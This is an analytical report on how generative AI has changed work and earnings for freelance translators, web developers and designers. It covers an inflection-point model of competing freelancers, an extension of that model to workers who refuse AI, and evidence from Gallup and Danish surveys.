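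A restaurant owner can now describe a site to an AI agent, look at the result and ask for changes. Website builders already let people fill in templates, but an agent can also add custom features such as a booking system. Working out what the site needs is also easier, because the owner sees any misunderstanding within minutes and doesn't have to explain the business to someone else first.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people outside the profession will take over much of its work. The programming languages COBOL and SQL raised similar hopes, but professionals still did most of the programming. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a lack of skilled judgement held other people back more than the difficulty of learning a language did. Their argument is strong for software that many people depend on, but it is weaker for a page listing a business's opening hours, which needs little judgement and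 which the owner can check.

The risk rises once the site takes money or stores personal details. An owner may see that the booking form works but not notice that anyone on the internet can read the bookings. It is worth paying a developer to check for this, but the owner has to know that the check is needed.

It is not clear how many small clients have stopped hiring developers. OpenAI says that 98% of its staff use its coding agents and that use by non-developers has grown 137-fold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). But the staff of an AI company are unusual, and 137-fold growth can start from very few users. In broader data from app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a sharp rise in new apps on two of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise, and more of the apps had hardly any users. We can't tell from this whether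 homemade websites are good enough, because a restaurant's site needs only a few hundred local visitors.

### Designers produce less and choose more

A designer making the restaurant's logo might once have spent days drawing three ideas. An image generator can produce 50 in an hour. The designer then rejects those that look like a competitor's logo or are hard to make out on a phone screen, and redraws the chosen one so that it prints cleanly at any size. They also set rules for colours and type so that the menu, sign and website look like they belong to the same restaurant.

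Interface designers can now have an agent turn a layout into a working page, which used to be a front-end developer's job. This makes it quicker to test a design on real people. AI can summarise interviews with diners about a restaurant's website, but the interviews may miss the problem. A diner may say the booking form looks fine, then phone the restaurant because they never noticed the button. A designer learns this by watching people use the site.

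Designers' work leaves no public record like GitHub's, so it is hard to tell how much time they now spend on each of these tasks. The clearest evidence is a 2026 study by Goldberg and Lam, which Demirer and colleagues cite. It found that generative AI greatly increased the supply of images on a stock image website and crowded out established sellers. Those sellers did almost nothing but produce images and had no clients to advise. A designer who develops a brand with its owner has more to offer, but the restaurant owner can also type a description into an image generator and pick a logo without hiring a designer.

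## Why did the same tool hurt translators and help web developers?

In 2023 a client could paste a letter into ChatGPT and get back a usable translation. A client who asked it for a website got pieces of code and still needed someone to put them together. ChatGPT could therefore replace a translator, but it mostly saved a web developer time. Researchers built a model based on this contrast. In it, better AI helps workers in every occupation up to a point, then hurts them. The researchers' data end in October 2023. AI can now build a simple website by itself, so web developers may since have passed that point.

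### One platform before and after ChatGPT

Qiao, Rui and Xiong collected the work histories of freelancers on a large platform that has clients in more than 180 countries and lets freelancers use ChatGPT. They compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release. They counted only jobs in each person's own field, so they excluded a translator's occasional typing job.

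The researchers matched translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs. They chose construction designers because ChatGPT could do little of that work. The matching left 2,276 people in the translation comparison and 3,139 in the web development one.

After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less relative to the construction designers, while web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. The drop in jobs translators accepted grew from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% that autumn, perhaps because clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT was good enough. The rise in jobs web developers accepted appeared immediately and stayed between about 4% and 9%.

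Other methods of comparison gave smaller effects. Qiao and colleagues gave each occupation its own trend over time, and then tried a synthetic control, a weighted mix of construction designers chosen to follow the same path before ChatGPT. In *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2024), a conference version of the study, they kept many more workers and gave extra weight to those who resembled the other group.

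| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched workers (main result) | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Separate trend for each occupation | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Synthetic control | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |
| Weighting | −4.0% | −11.6% | +3.6% | +32.7% |

The directions of the effects never change, but the earnings figures are less exact than they look. Web developers accepted a job in their field in only about a fifth of the months in the data, so most months show earnings of zero. The researchers analysed the logarithm of earnings. Zero has no logarithm, so they must have first added something to each figure, probably $1. This makes the result depend heavily on how many months have any earnings.

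If a developer went from earning $1,000 a month in 20 of every 100 months to earning it in 27, their earnings would rise by 35%, but this method would report a rise of about 62%. The 66.5% figure is therefore good evidence that web developers' earnings rose, but not of how much they rose.

### Experienced translators lost more

Qiao and colleagues also split the translators by how many jobs they had done before ChatGPT. Accepted jobs fell by about 14% among those with more past jobs than the median, and by about 4% among the rest. Among web developers, the effect did not clearly differ by experience.

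The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026), concludes that experienced translators seem more likely to leave the market. But the researchers measured accepted jobs, so their data can't distinguish a translator who has lost clients and wants them back from one who has moved on to other work. Translators who had been getting the most jobs also had the most jobs to lose.

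Qiao and colleagues suggest that experienced translators may have foreseen trouble and chosen to leave, or that experience no longer won them as much work. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied contracts on the freelance platform Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers' skills and background predicted demand less well in the categories most exposed to AI, and price predicted it better. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than others and may have been hit hardest.

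Experience here means the number of jobs someone has done on one platform. A person can translate 500 product descriptions there without learning anything a hospital would pay extra for. The finding about experience therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that specialists such as medical translators have kept their clients.

### The inflection-point model

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite results with a model of competing freelancers. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. AI affects freelancers in two ways as *a* rises. It lowers the cost of doing a job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, which is the productivity effect. It also leads some clients to use AI themselves, which is the displacement effect. The price of a job is:

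price = S(a) − b × total number of jobs

S(a) is the price at which the last client would stop buying. It falls as AI improves, whether or not any particular freelancer uses AI. The number *b* is how much the price drops for each extra job freelancers take on.

Each of *n* identical freelancers chooses how many jobs to do, taking the others' choices as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. If one freelancer does *q* jobs and the others do *R* between them, that freelancer's profit is:

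profit = q × [S(a) − b(q + R) − (1 − a)c]

Taking on another job brings in its price minus its cost, but also lowers the price of the freelancer's other jobs. Profit is highest when these effects balance:

S(a) − (1 − a)c − 2bq − bR = 0

Because the freelancers are identical, *R* equals (n − 1)q, which gives:

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] ÷ [(n + 1)b]

Each freelancer's profit then works out as *b* times *q* squared, so work and profit rise and fall together. When *a* increases slightly, the top of the fraction changes by S′(a) + c. Here *c* is the cost saved, and S′(a), a negative number, is the fall in what clients will pay. Freelancers gain while the saving is larger than the fall. The inflection point is where the two cancel:

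S′(a) + c = 0

For example, let S(a) = 60 − 10a², c = 10 and b = 1, with ten freelancers. Then S′(a) = −20a, so the inflection point is at a = 0.5, when AI can do half the tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer | Revenue per freelancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 14.55 | 4.55 | 20.7 | 66.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9.77 | 4.77 | 22.8 | 46.6 |
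| 1 | 0 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Suppose clients in another occupation find it easier to use AI themselves, so that S(a) = 60 − 40a². The inflection point comes much earlier, at a = 0.125. When AI can do half the tasks, each freelancer has 4.09 jobs, fewer than the 4.55 they had without AI. The same tool has helped freelancers in the first occupation and hurt those in the second, although both groups use it equally well.

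Translation probably resembled this second occupation in 2023. ChatGPT could also do a larger share of a translator's tasks than of a web developer's, because a website needed several things besides the code that ChatGPT could write. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas argues that the outcome depends on how many tasks a job contains and how much more people buy when the price falls.

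Another result from the study fits this explanation. Web developers in the United States gained about 16% more jobs, compared with 6% for those elsewhere, while location made no difference for translators. Americans may have had better access to ChatGPT or been more familiar with it, which would help developers who use it to work faster but not translators whose clients have stopped ordering translations.

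### What the model leaves out

In the example, revenue falls from the start, even while the number of jobs and the freelancer's profit are rising. Profit rises because each job takes much less to do, which for most freelancers mainly means less of their own time. By the inflection point, they are doing slightly more jobs in about half the time. They are better off only if they have a good use for the hours they save.

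The web developers' revenue rose in the data, so demand must have responded more strongly to price than in the example, where a 1% price cut at the start brings in only about 0.3% more orders. A stronger response is possible in the model, but revenue can then begin to fall before the inflection point, while profit is still growing.

The number of freelancers also stays fixed in the model. In reality, rising profits attract newcomers, and AI makes it easier for them to start. If an eleventh freelancer joins the ten in the example at the inflection point, each has 4.38 jobs, fewer than before AI, and the whole gain in profit disappears too.

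The idea that an occupation can't recover once it has passed its inflection point depends on the shape of S(a). Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave freelancers slowly at first and then faster, because clients learn from one another and software firms build tools for them. This is plausible, but clients with the simplest jobs might instead leave as soon as AI becomes usable, while the rest stay for years. Better AI could then hurt freelancers at first and later help those who remain.

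### Thirteen markets and two releases

To test the model, Qiao and colleagues added eleven more markets and estimated the effects of the original ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, separately from those of the more capable GPT-4, released in March 2023. They again used construction designers as the comparison group. The last column of the table shows the further change in jobs after GPT-4.

| Market | Change in jobs over the whole period | Change after ChatGPT | Further change after GPT-4 |
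| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation and localisation | −9.0% | −7.1% | −2.5% |
| Professional and business writing | −7.6% | −4.4% | −4.2% |
| Language tutoring and interpreting | −6.9% | −3.6% | −4.3% |
| Information security | +5.7% | +11.2% | −6.2% |
| Web development | +6.4% | +6.3% | +0.1% |
| Financial planning | +7.7% | +10.5% | −3.1% |
| Game development | +9.5% | +7.3% | +2.6% |
| Online community management | +9.6% | +11.6% | −2.3% |
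| Project management | +10.5% | +8.1% | +2.7% |
| Corporate law | +13.0% | +13.4% | −0.5% |
| Data mining | +16.5% | +13.2% | +3.7% |
| Marketing and public relations | +21.0% | +14.0% | +7.7% |
| Photography | +23.9% | +14.9% | +9.9% |

Under the model, a market can gain from both releases, lose from both, or gain from the first and lose from the second. The model rules out a loss followed by a gain, and no market showed that pattern.

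This is a weak test because only the three markets that lost work after the first release could have broken the rule. If the second change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, all three would still have fallen again one time in eight. The four apparent switches from gain to loss are also uncertain, since none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. And the data cover less than three months between the two releases, which is very little time to tell their effects apart.

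Photography is a bigger problem because photographers gained more jobs than anyone else, although a chatbot that writes text can't do much to help them take pictures. Their gain suggests that construction designers were losing work for some other reason, which would make every other market look better by comparison than it was. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and may have cut demand for new buildings. Qiao and colleagues found no difference in trends before ChatGPT, but they checked only six months, and higher rates can take longer than that to affect construction.

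If construction designers lost about 6% of their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, then ChatGPT didn't help web developers at all, and translators' true loss was nearer 14%. The two occupations would still differ by as much, so the contrast between them is more reliable than the claim that web developers gained.

### Why another study found fewer coding jobs

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for software, app and web development fell by about 21%. This need not contradict the other study's finding that the tool helped web developers, because the two studies measured different things, possibly on different platforms.

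Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted the jobs that clients advertised, while Qiao and colleagues counted the jobs that freelancers accepted. Clients fill as few as 25% of the jobs they advertise. If they advertise 100 jobs and fill 25, then later advertise 79 and fill 27, advertised jobs have fallen by 21% while accepted jobs have risen by 8%. This could happen if most of the clients who stopped advertising would never have hired anyone.

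Demirci and colleagues also looked at the whole market, whereas Qiao and colleagues followed individuals who already had work on the platform before ChatGPT. Suppose 500 developers share 1,000 jobs, and a year later 400 share 850. The market has shrunk by 15%, but the remaining developers have about 6% more jobs each on average. Qiao and colleagues did measure total accepted jobs in the eleven additional markets, where the totals moved in the same direction as the average freelancer's work. They couldn't do this for translation or web development because the platform limits how much data anyone can retrieve. Their study therefore doesn't establish whether the total amount of web development work rose.

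The estimated drop in coding posts also depends on the comparison group. Demirci and colleagues compared coding with data entry, audio and video work. Their averages before and after ChatGPT's release show that posts fell in all of these fields, but much more in data entry than in video. Comparing coding with data entry alone would give a drop of about 11%, with video alone about 25%, and with construction designers a different figure again.

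The mix of work probably also explains some of the difference. Demirci and colleagues' category includes other work besides web development. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes a study of freelance platforms which found that demand fell for translation and simple programming but rose for some other skills. Established developers may do less of the simple work. Demirci and colleagues left translation out because Google Translate had already affected it, so their study doesn't contradict the result for translators.

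Both studies could therefore be right about what they measured, since clients may have posted fewer coding jobs while established web developers did slightly better. However, Demirci and colleagues found more bids per post in the writing and coding fields they studied, which suggests that many other freelancers were finding it harder to get work.

### Has AI passed the point for web development?

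Since 2023, agents have cut the cost of writing code much further, and more clients can do without a web developer. A review that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues completed in September 2025 collected evidence that demand on freelance platforms had fallen by 20–50% for skills that AI could easily replace, such as writing and translation, but the effect on web development is harder to judge.

The most recent data come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Web development's share of job posts on Upwork fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category. Website and app design fell by the next most, 0.68 points.

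A falling share of posts doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. If web development fell from 14% to 12% of posts while total posts grew by a sixth, the number of web development posts would stay the same. Mobile app development gained 2.27 points of share, more than web development lost. Agents can write code for apps as well as websites, so a general replacement of coders doesn't explain why one share rose while the other fell. Clients may be ordering apps instead of websites, or building simple websites themselves and hiring people for harder work.

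Other evidence from the platforms is more favourable to developers. According to Upwork figures reported in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), freelancers who spent at least a quarter of their work on coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022, though some of that increase will be inflation. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* says that building software by describing it to an AI has not replaced the need to hire freelancers for web design and development. Upwork makes money from such hiring, and neither source gives the number of web development jobs.

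In the model, better AI lowers the price of a job both before and after the inflection point, so higher pay per job is hard to fit into it. For the same reason, falling rates wouldn't show that web developers had passed that point. To show that, both the number of jobs and the profit on them would have to fall.

Clients appear to be turning to AI instead of freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied companies that used the expense software Ramp and were buying freelance work online before ChatGPT. The share of their spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies had stopped using the platforms by mid-2025. But some would have stopped without AI, because Stevens chose companies that were already using the platforms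 in 2022. The figures also cover every kind of freelance work.

Companies are also building software that they used to buy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a survey of organisations in May and June 2026 said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. It also reports that purchased software took a growing share of US investment, so a wider shift from buying to building isn't visible yet. The effect on developers depends on who builds the software. A company that replaces a subscription with its own tool needs more of its developers' time if they write the tool, but not if its sales staff do.

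Demand for employed developers seems to be growing. Freelancer's *Is AI replacing software developers?* (2026) says that US job advertisements for software developers have risen by about 15% since February 2025, while those for all jobs have fallen by about 7%. Freelancer is another platform that profits from hiring. Software advertisements had also fallen a long way before February 2025, so some of the rise may be a recovery.

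AI has probably passed the inflection point for simple websites, because the owner can now get a finished site from an AI agent, just as a translator's client could get a finished text in 2023. There is little sign so far that it has done so for larger projects.

A convincing test would repeat Qiao and colleagues' study for the period since coding agents arrived in early 2025. It would need to count accepted web development jobs, in total and per developer, and separate small sites from large projects. It would also need to measure developers' hours and spending on AI, because profit can rise while revenue falls. If jobs and profit fell after each major release, and fell most on work for clients who got access to agents first, AI would be the most likely cause. A single drop across the market could just as easily come from a weak economy.

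## What does economic theory predict for someone who refuses?

In the inflection-point model, a freelancer who refuses AI while competitors use it loses most of their profit and leaves the market early. If all freelancers refuse, each loses much less, but clients can still turn to AI. Refusing makes a freelancer better off only under conditions that the model leaves out, such as clients who will pay more for work they know a person did.

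### One refuser among nine users

Qiao and colleagues assume that every freelancer uses AI. This report extends their model to someone who refuses, using standard mathematics. *Union Attitudes to Labor-saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) gives a general formula for competitors with unequal costs, and the refuser is a special case.

The refuser's cost per job stays at *c*, while the cost of the other n − 1 freelancers falls to (1 − a)c. All of them sell the same service at the same price. Each takes on jobs until the price exceeds their cost by *b* times their number of jobs. A user's cost is lower by *ac*, so each user does ac ÷ b more jobs than the refuser. Putting this into the price equation gives the refuser's number of jobs:

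q = [S(a) − c − (n − 1)ac] ÷ [(n + 1)b]

Profit is again *b* times *q* squared. The term (n − 1)ac is the effect of the competitors' savings, which lead them to take on more jobs and push the price down.

The table uses the numbers from the earlier example (S(a) = 60 − 10a², c = 10, b = 1, ten freelancers), with AI able to do 30% of the tasks.

| Situation | Price per job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
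| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 14.55 | 4.55 | 20.7 |
| All ten use AI | 11.74 | 4.74 | 22.4 |
| One refuses: the refuser | 12.01 | 2.01 | 4.0 |
| One refuses: each of the nine users | 12.01 | 5.01 | 25.1 |
| All ten refuse | 14.46 | 4.46 | 19.9 |

A freelancer who refuses to use AI while nine competitors use it gives up 82% of the profit they could have made with it. Part of that profit goes to the competitors, who each earn 12% more than they would if all ten used AI.

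A freelancer who refuses to use AI leaves the market when AI can do about 52% of the tasks, because the price of a job has then fallen to 10, which is what the job costs them. Freelancers who use AI are making close to their highest profit at that point, so refusing makes a freelancer leave sooner. Since most of a freelancer's cost is their own time, someone with another income might accept a lower price and stay longer.

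The effect of refusing depends heavily on the number of competitors. A refuser with one competitor instead of nine loses 22% of profit. With 99 competitors, the refuser is driven out of the market once AI can do 5% of the tasks. A translator of a rare language is closer to having one competitor, and a logo designer on a global platform is closer to having 99.

Farmers have faced the same problem. Weltagrarbericht, a website about an international assessment of agriculture, describes the "treadmill" that the economist Cochrane identified in 1958. Farmers who adopt a cheaper method early earn extra profit, but prices fall as others adopt it. Anyone still using the old method then gets the lower price without the lower costs.

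Prices can fall much further than the 19% in the example. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied a Chinese platform for commissioned art after someone leaked an advanced image generator. Average prices fell by 64% and orders rose by 121%. The paper reports that revenue rose by 56%, but those two changes together would cut revenue by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80), so the price figure is only a rough guide. Still, few artists working by hand could absorb a price cut close to that size.

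### Refusing together

If all ten freelancers refuse, each earns 19.9, which is 11% less than if all ten use AI. Refusing keeps the price up, but they lose the savings from using AI. They would earn more by refusing together only if clients valued the profession more because nobody in it used AI.

Let *D* be the amount that universal refusal adds to what clients will pay per job. Refusing together beats using AI together only if *D* is larger than the saving they give up:

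D > ac

In the example, *D* has to exceed 3. But a freelancer who refuses alone adds only a tenth of *D*, and all ten benefit from it. If each refuser adds D/n, refusing raises the top of the fraction in the formula by D/n and lowers it by *n* times *ac*. A lone refuser therefore gains only if:

D > n²ac

This comes to 300, in a market where even the keenest client would pay no more than about 59 for a job.

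When *D* is between 3 and 300, freelancers face a collective-action problem, because the choice that is best for each of them leaves them all worse off. The next table shows one freelancer's profit when *D* is 10.

| What the other nine do | Profit from using AI | Profit from refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| Refuse | 64.1 | 28.9 |

Each freelancer earns more by using AI, whatever the others do, so all ten use it and earn 22.4 each, although each would earn 28.9 if they all refused. A promise to refuse doesn't change this unless the penalty for breaking it exceeds 35.3, which is more than a freelancer earns by keeping it.

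*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds a similar problem among employers. A company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the workers then spend less, which hurts every company in the market. With *N* companies, the one that automates bears only 1/*N* of that damage. Non-binding agreements fail in this model too, and the problem gets worse as the number of competitors grows. The paper's solution is a tax on automation, which changes what is profitable for each company individually.

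An informal agreement among Bangladeshi freelancers failed in much this way. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 of them in mid-2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One described an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but said people had ended up charging one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and design templates and AI second, so AI may not have been the main cause. Of the 21 interviewees who used AI, 13 also said it was replacing freelance work. Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind", because each of them adopts AI to stay competitive while the same tools lower the price of the work. However, none of them said their own use had lowered their prices, and most were students, so the interviews illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is.

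Workers may also care about more than profit. In the example, each freelancer takes in 64.6 before costs if all refuse and 55.6 if all use AI. If all refuse, each therefore gets 16% more revenue for about 35% more work. People who are short of paid hours might prefer that, even if clients place no extra value on human work.

Theories of trade unions lead to a similar conclusion. Dowrick and Spencer find that unions tend to oppose labour-saving technology when they care more about jobs than pay and when lower labour costs create little extra demand for workers. *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change* (Lommerud, Meland and Straume, 2006) gives the same two conditions. In Dowrick and Spencer's model, an industry-wide union is more likely to object than a union at one company, because a company that adopts the technology can win work from its rivals. A freelancer has the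 same reason to adopt it.

### When clients use AI themselves

Refusal removes competition from colleagues who use AI, but not from AI itself. S(a) still falls as AI improves, so ten refusers in the example earn 19.9, down from 20.7 before AI.

The difference is small there because clients are slow to switch. It is much larger in the version that resembles translation, where S(a) = 60 − 40a². When AI can do half the tasks, each freelancer earns 13.2 if all refuse and 16.7 if all use AI. A lone refuser leaves earlier, when AI can do about 46% of the tasks. When AI can do the whole job, each freelancer earns 0.8 if all refuse.

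Clients can offer less without using AI themselves. A Bangladeshi marketing freelancer told Hasan that when she asks why a client is offering less, the client replies, "I can do this with AI, too." Freelancers are also easy to replace. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that a company can let a freelance contract expire without paying severance, and that the tasks are usually well defined.

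Workers could affect S(a) if refusing made AI worse. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) assumes that AI output would be worth nothing if no human creators remained. Under that assumption, AI can't replace all of them, and in the long run AI users and human creators earn equal profits. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model how AI could deteriorate as people delegate more of their work to it. But existing AI models would keep working if translators stopped supplying new texts, and so far AI has kept improving. Withholding work from training is also a collective-action problem that involves far more than ten people.

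### What could make refusal pay

The result changes most if clients can tell human work from AI-assisted work and value the human work more. The refuser then keeps the whole benefit instead of sharing it with nine competitors. A premium of *ac* per job makes up for the lost savings. This is 3 on a market price of 11.74, or 26%. The premium has to grow as AI improves. When AI can do 80% of the tasks, the refuser needs a premium of 8 on a market price of 6.69, so they must charge more than twice as much as everyone else.

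Researchers could test this by offering clients the same job with and without proof that a person did it, and measuring whether clients pay enough extra for the proven version to cover the additional time. The proof is important because clients can't easily check who or what did the work, as the Belgian freelancers' undisclosed use of machine translation showed.

AI's work may also need a human check before anyone can use it. Clients would then still have to hire someone, and S(a) would fall more slowly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking depends on people with long experience, who are scarce, so their wages may rise. But it warns that companies may skip the check if it gets too expensive.

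Even if checking AI's work pays well, not everyone who refuses to use AI can benefit. A web developer who writes code by hand could still take on repairs to a client's AI-built site. One developer told Hasan that clients often build 60–70% of a project with AI, get stuck and need a fairly senior person to finish it. But a translator who turns down post-editing turns down the checking itself. If checkers are scarce, their hourly pay should rise as AI produces more work to check. The low rates for post-editing suggest that this hasn't happened for most translators.

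A refuser also does better if skilled workers are in short supply. In the model, the nine AI users can take on as many extra jobs as they like. If they can't do more than they did before AI, the lone refuser keeps 4.10 jobs instead of 2.01 and earns 16.8. Using AI would still be more profitable, at 30.2, but the refuser stays in business. This might apply where the law requires a certified translator. The advantage wouldn't last if AI freed up competitors' time or helped newcomers qualify. Signs of a shortage would be clients facing long waits, few bids per job and stable rates even as most of the profession adopts AI.

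Refusing would be an advantage if AI didn't lower costs. If AI raised them by 19%, nine users would each have a cost of 11.9 per job, and a lone refuser would earn about twice as much as they could by using AI too. This was a serious possibility for experienced developers in early 2025, but the slowdown in METR's first trial is no longer a guide to current tools.

AI has kept improving this year. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight. The experiment compared two AI models on a programming task from AI research, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves a web developer. A direct test would randomly assign whole jobs to be done with or without AI and count all the hours, including corrections, until the client accepts the work.

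Finally, people who use AI may lose skill. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models workers whose skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 when they rely on AI. They earn an amount equal to their skill without AI and a fixed amount with it. Experts adopt AI only if it pays more than 1. But once everyone depends on it, they may not stop using it until it pays less than about 0.32, or 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. Temporarily cheap AI can therefore leave a whole profession earning, say, 0.7 with AI when its members could have earned 1 as experts.

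In that situation, someone who never adopted AI earns 1 and is better off than everyone else. Someone who gives it up later starts with almost no skill and has to relearn it. The advantage can also grow as more people use AI. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) assume that AI-assisted work loses value as it becomes more similar.

In these models, cheaper work by AI users doesn't lower the price of expert work, so they leave out the main danger to someone who refuses AI. It is also unclear how much skill professionals lose by using it. Frigerio and colleagues cite research suggesting that unused cognitive skills can halve within weeks or months, but note that experiments with AI haven't established lasting losses. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) shows that more AI assistance can reduce productivity in the long run if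 the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain. Researchers could measure that loss by testing AI users and non-users on work done without AI, once at the start and again a year or two later. They could also check whether clients pay more to those who kept their skills.

Workers can keep a skill without refusing AI altogether. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers who are less skilled than the AI produce less now when they do a task themselves, but become more skilled and can earn more later. A junior translator could get some of that benefit by translating a few texts a week from scratch and using AI for the rest.

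## Do professionals who refuse AI keep their work?

No study seems to have followed professionals who refuse AI over time, or isolated refusal as the reason someone kept or lost work. The closest evidence comes from comparing people who use AI with people who don't. In the United States, technology workers who rarely use it are more likely to be unemployed after a layoff, though refusal may explain little of the gap. In Denmark, workers who didn't use chatbots did as well as those who did, at least until the end of 2024. Some freelancers with loyal clients have refused AI and stayed busy, but many artists who refuse it report lower incomes. Employees are less free to refuse, and a legal exemption from using AI doesn't guarantee that they will keep their jobs.

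### The Gallup survey

In February 2026 the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 US workers, including 660 who were unemployed because of a layoff. In the technology industry, the predicted probability of a layoff was about 18% for workers who used AI less than monthly and 6% for those who used it at least monthly, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*.

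The gap was smaller in other industries. In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, Gallup's own account of the survey, James and Pendell define non-users as people who use AI once a year or less. Non-users made up 62% of laid-off workers and 50% of employed ones, so a non-user was about 1.6 times as likely as a user to be in the laid-off group (0.62 ÷ 0.38).

Gallup found these differences even after allowing for age, education and industry. But it asked people how often they used AI, not whether they had refused to. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 US employees to study who uses AI at work. In early 2026, over 40% of senior leaders used it several times a week, compared with just over 20% of staff who managed nobody. Employees who thought their employer had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely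 to use it that often. Many non-users therefore probably have jobs where nobody has given them a reason to use AI.

This matters because companies don't cut all kinds of jobs equally. A technology company might have 100 developers, 90 of whom use AI, and 100 support staff, 30 of whom do. If it cut 5% of the developers and 20% of the support staff without considering who uses AI, it would lay off about 18% of its non-users and 9% of its users. Allowing for industry wouldn't remove this difference, because all these employees work in the same industry. James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in role or skill could explain the gap.

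The survey also counted job losses only among people who were still unemployed. Suppose companies lay off one in every 100 users and one in every 100 non-users each month. If users find a new job after two months and non-users after six, about two in every 100 users and six in every 100 non-users will be out of work when the survey is taken. The layoff risk is the same, but non-users appear three times as likely to have lost their jobs. Gallup adjusted for how long ago people had lost their jobs, but this can't correct for leaving out those who had already found new ones.

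The estimate for technology workers is also based on a small sample. They made up 13% of the laid-off group, or about 86 of the 660 people if the raw sample had the same proportions.

Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main cause. Most gave reasons such as restructuring or cost-cutting, though decisions about AI could still be behind those. US employers, however, attributed about 40% of the job cuts they announced in one month to AI, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by The Spokesman-Review. But a company that replaces a department with AI may dismiss the people who used it along with those who refused.

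Refusal may still explain part of the gap. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, suggests that frequent users may get more done, or that employers may be watching how often people use AI. Either would put people who refuse to use AI at risk. To measure that risk, Gallup would have to ask people in the same job whether they had chosen not to use AI, then record who lost work over the following years.

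### Danish workers before and after ChatGPT

One study has followed non-users over time. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers but not translators or designers.

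Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings. They used difference-in-differences to compare how users' and non-users' earnings had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and could rule out an average gain or loss of more than 2%. Software developers showed no significant effect either, although the estimate for a single occupation is less precise. Chatbot users did earn more than similar workers who didn't use them, by about 9% if their employer encouraged the use and 4% if it didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out.

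The workers who used AI had been better paid all along, so someone looking only at the 2024 figures could wrongly conclude that refusing AI cost workers 9% of their pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard's data include some workers who come close to being refusers. At workplaces that encouraged AI, provided a chatbot and trained staff to use it, about 7% of workers had never used one for work. Across all workplaces that encouraged AI, few non-users can have lacked the opportunity to use a chatbot, though some may have had no need for one. These workers fared about as well as non-users at other workplaces.

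Non-users may also have missed out on career changes. Since ChatGPT's release, AI users have been more likely than non-users to move to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved have grown 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But people starting a new kind of work may be keener to try AI, so using it didn't necessarily help them move.

This is the best evidence that not using AI doesn't have to harm an employee, but it doesn't show that refusing is safe now. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of a developer's work. Everyone in the sample also had a job in one of the 11 occupations when Humlum and Vestergaard chose whom to survey, so the sample would miss anyone who had already lost their job and left the occupation. The study also excludes freelancers.

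### What recruiters look for

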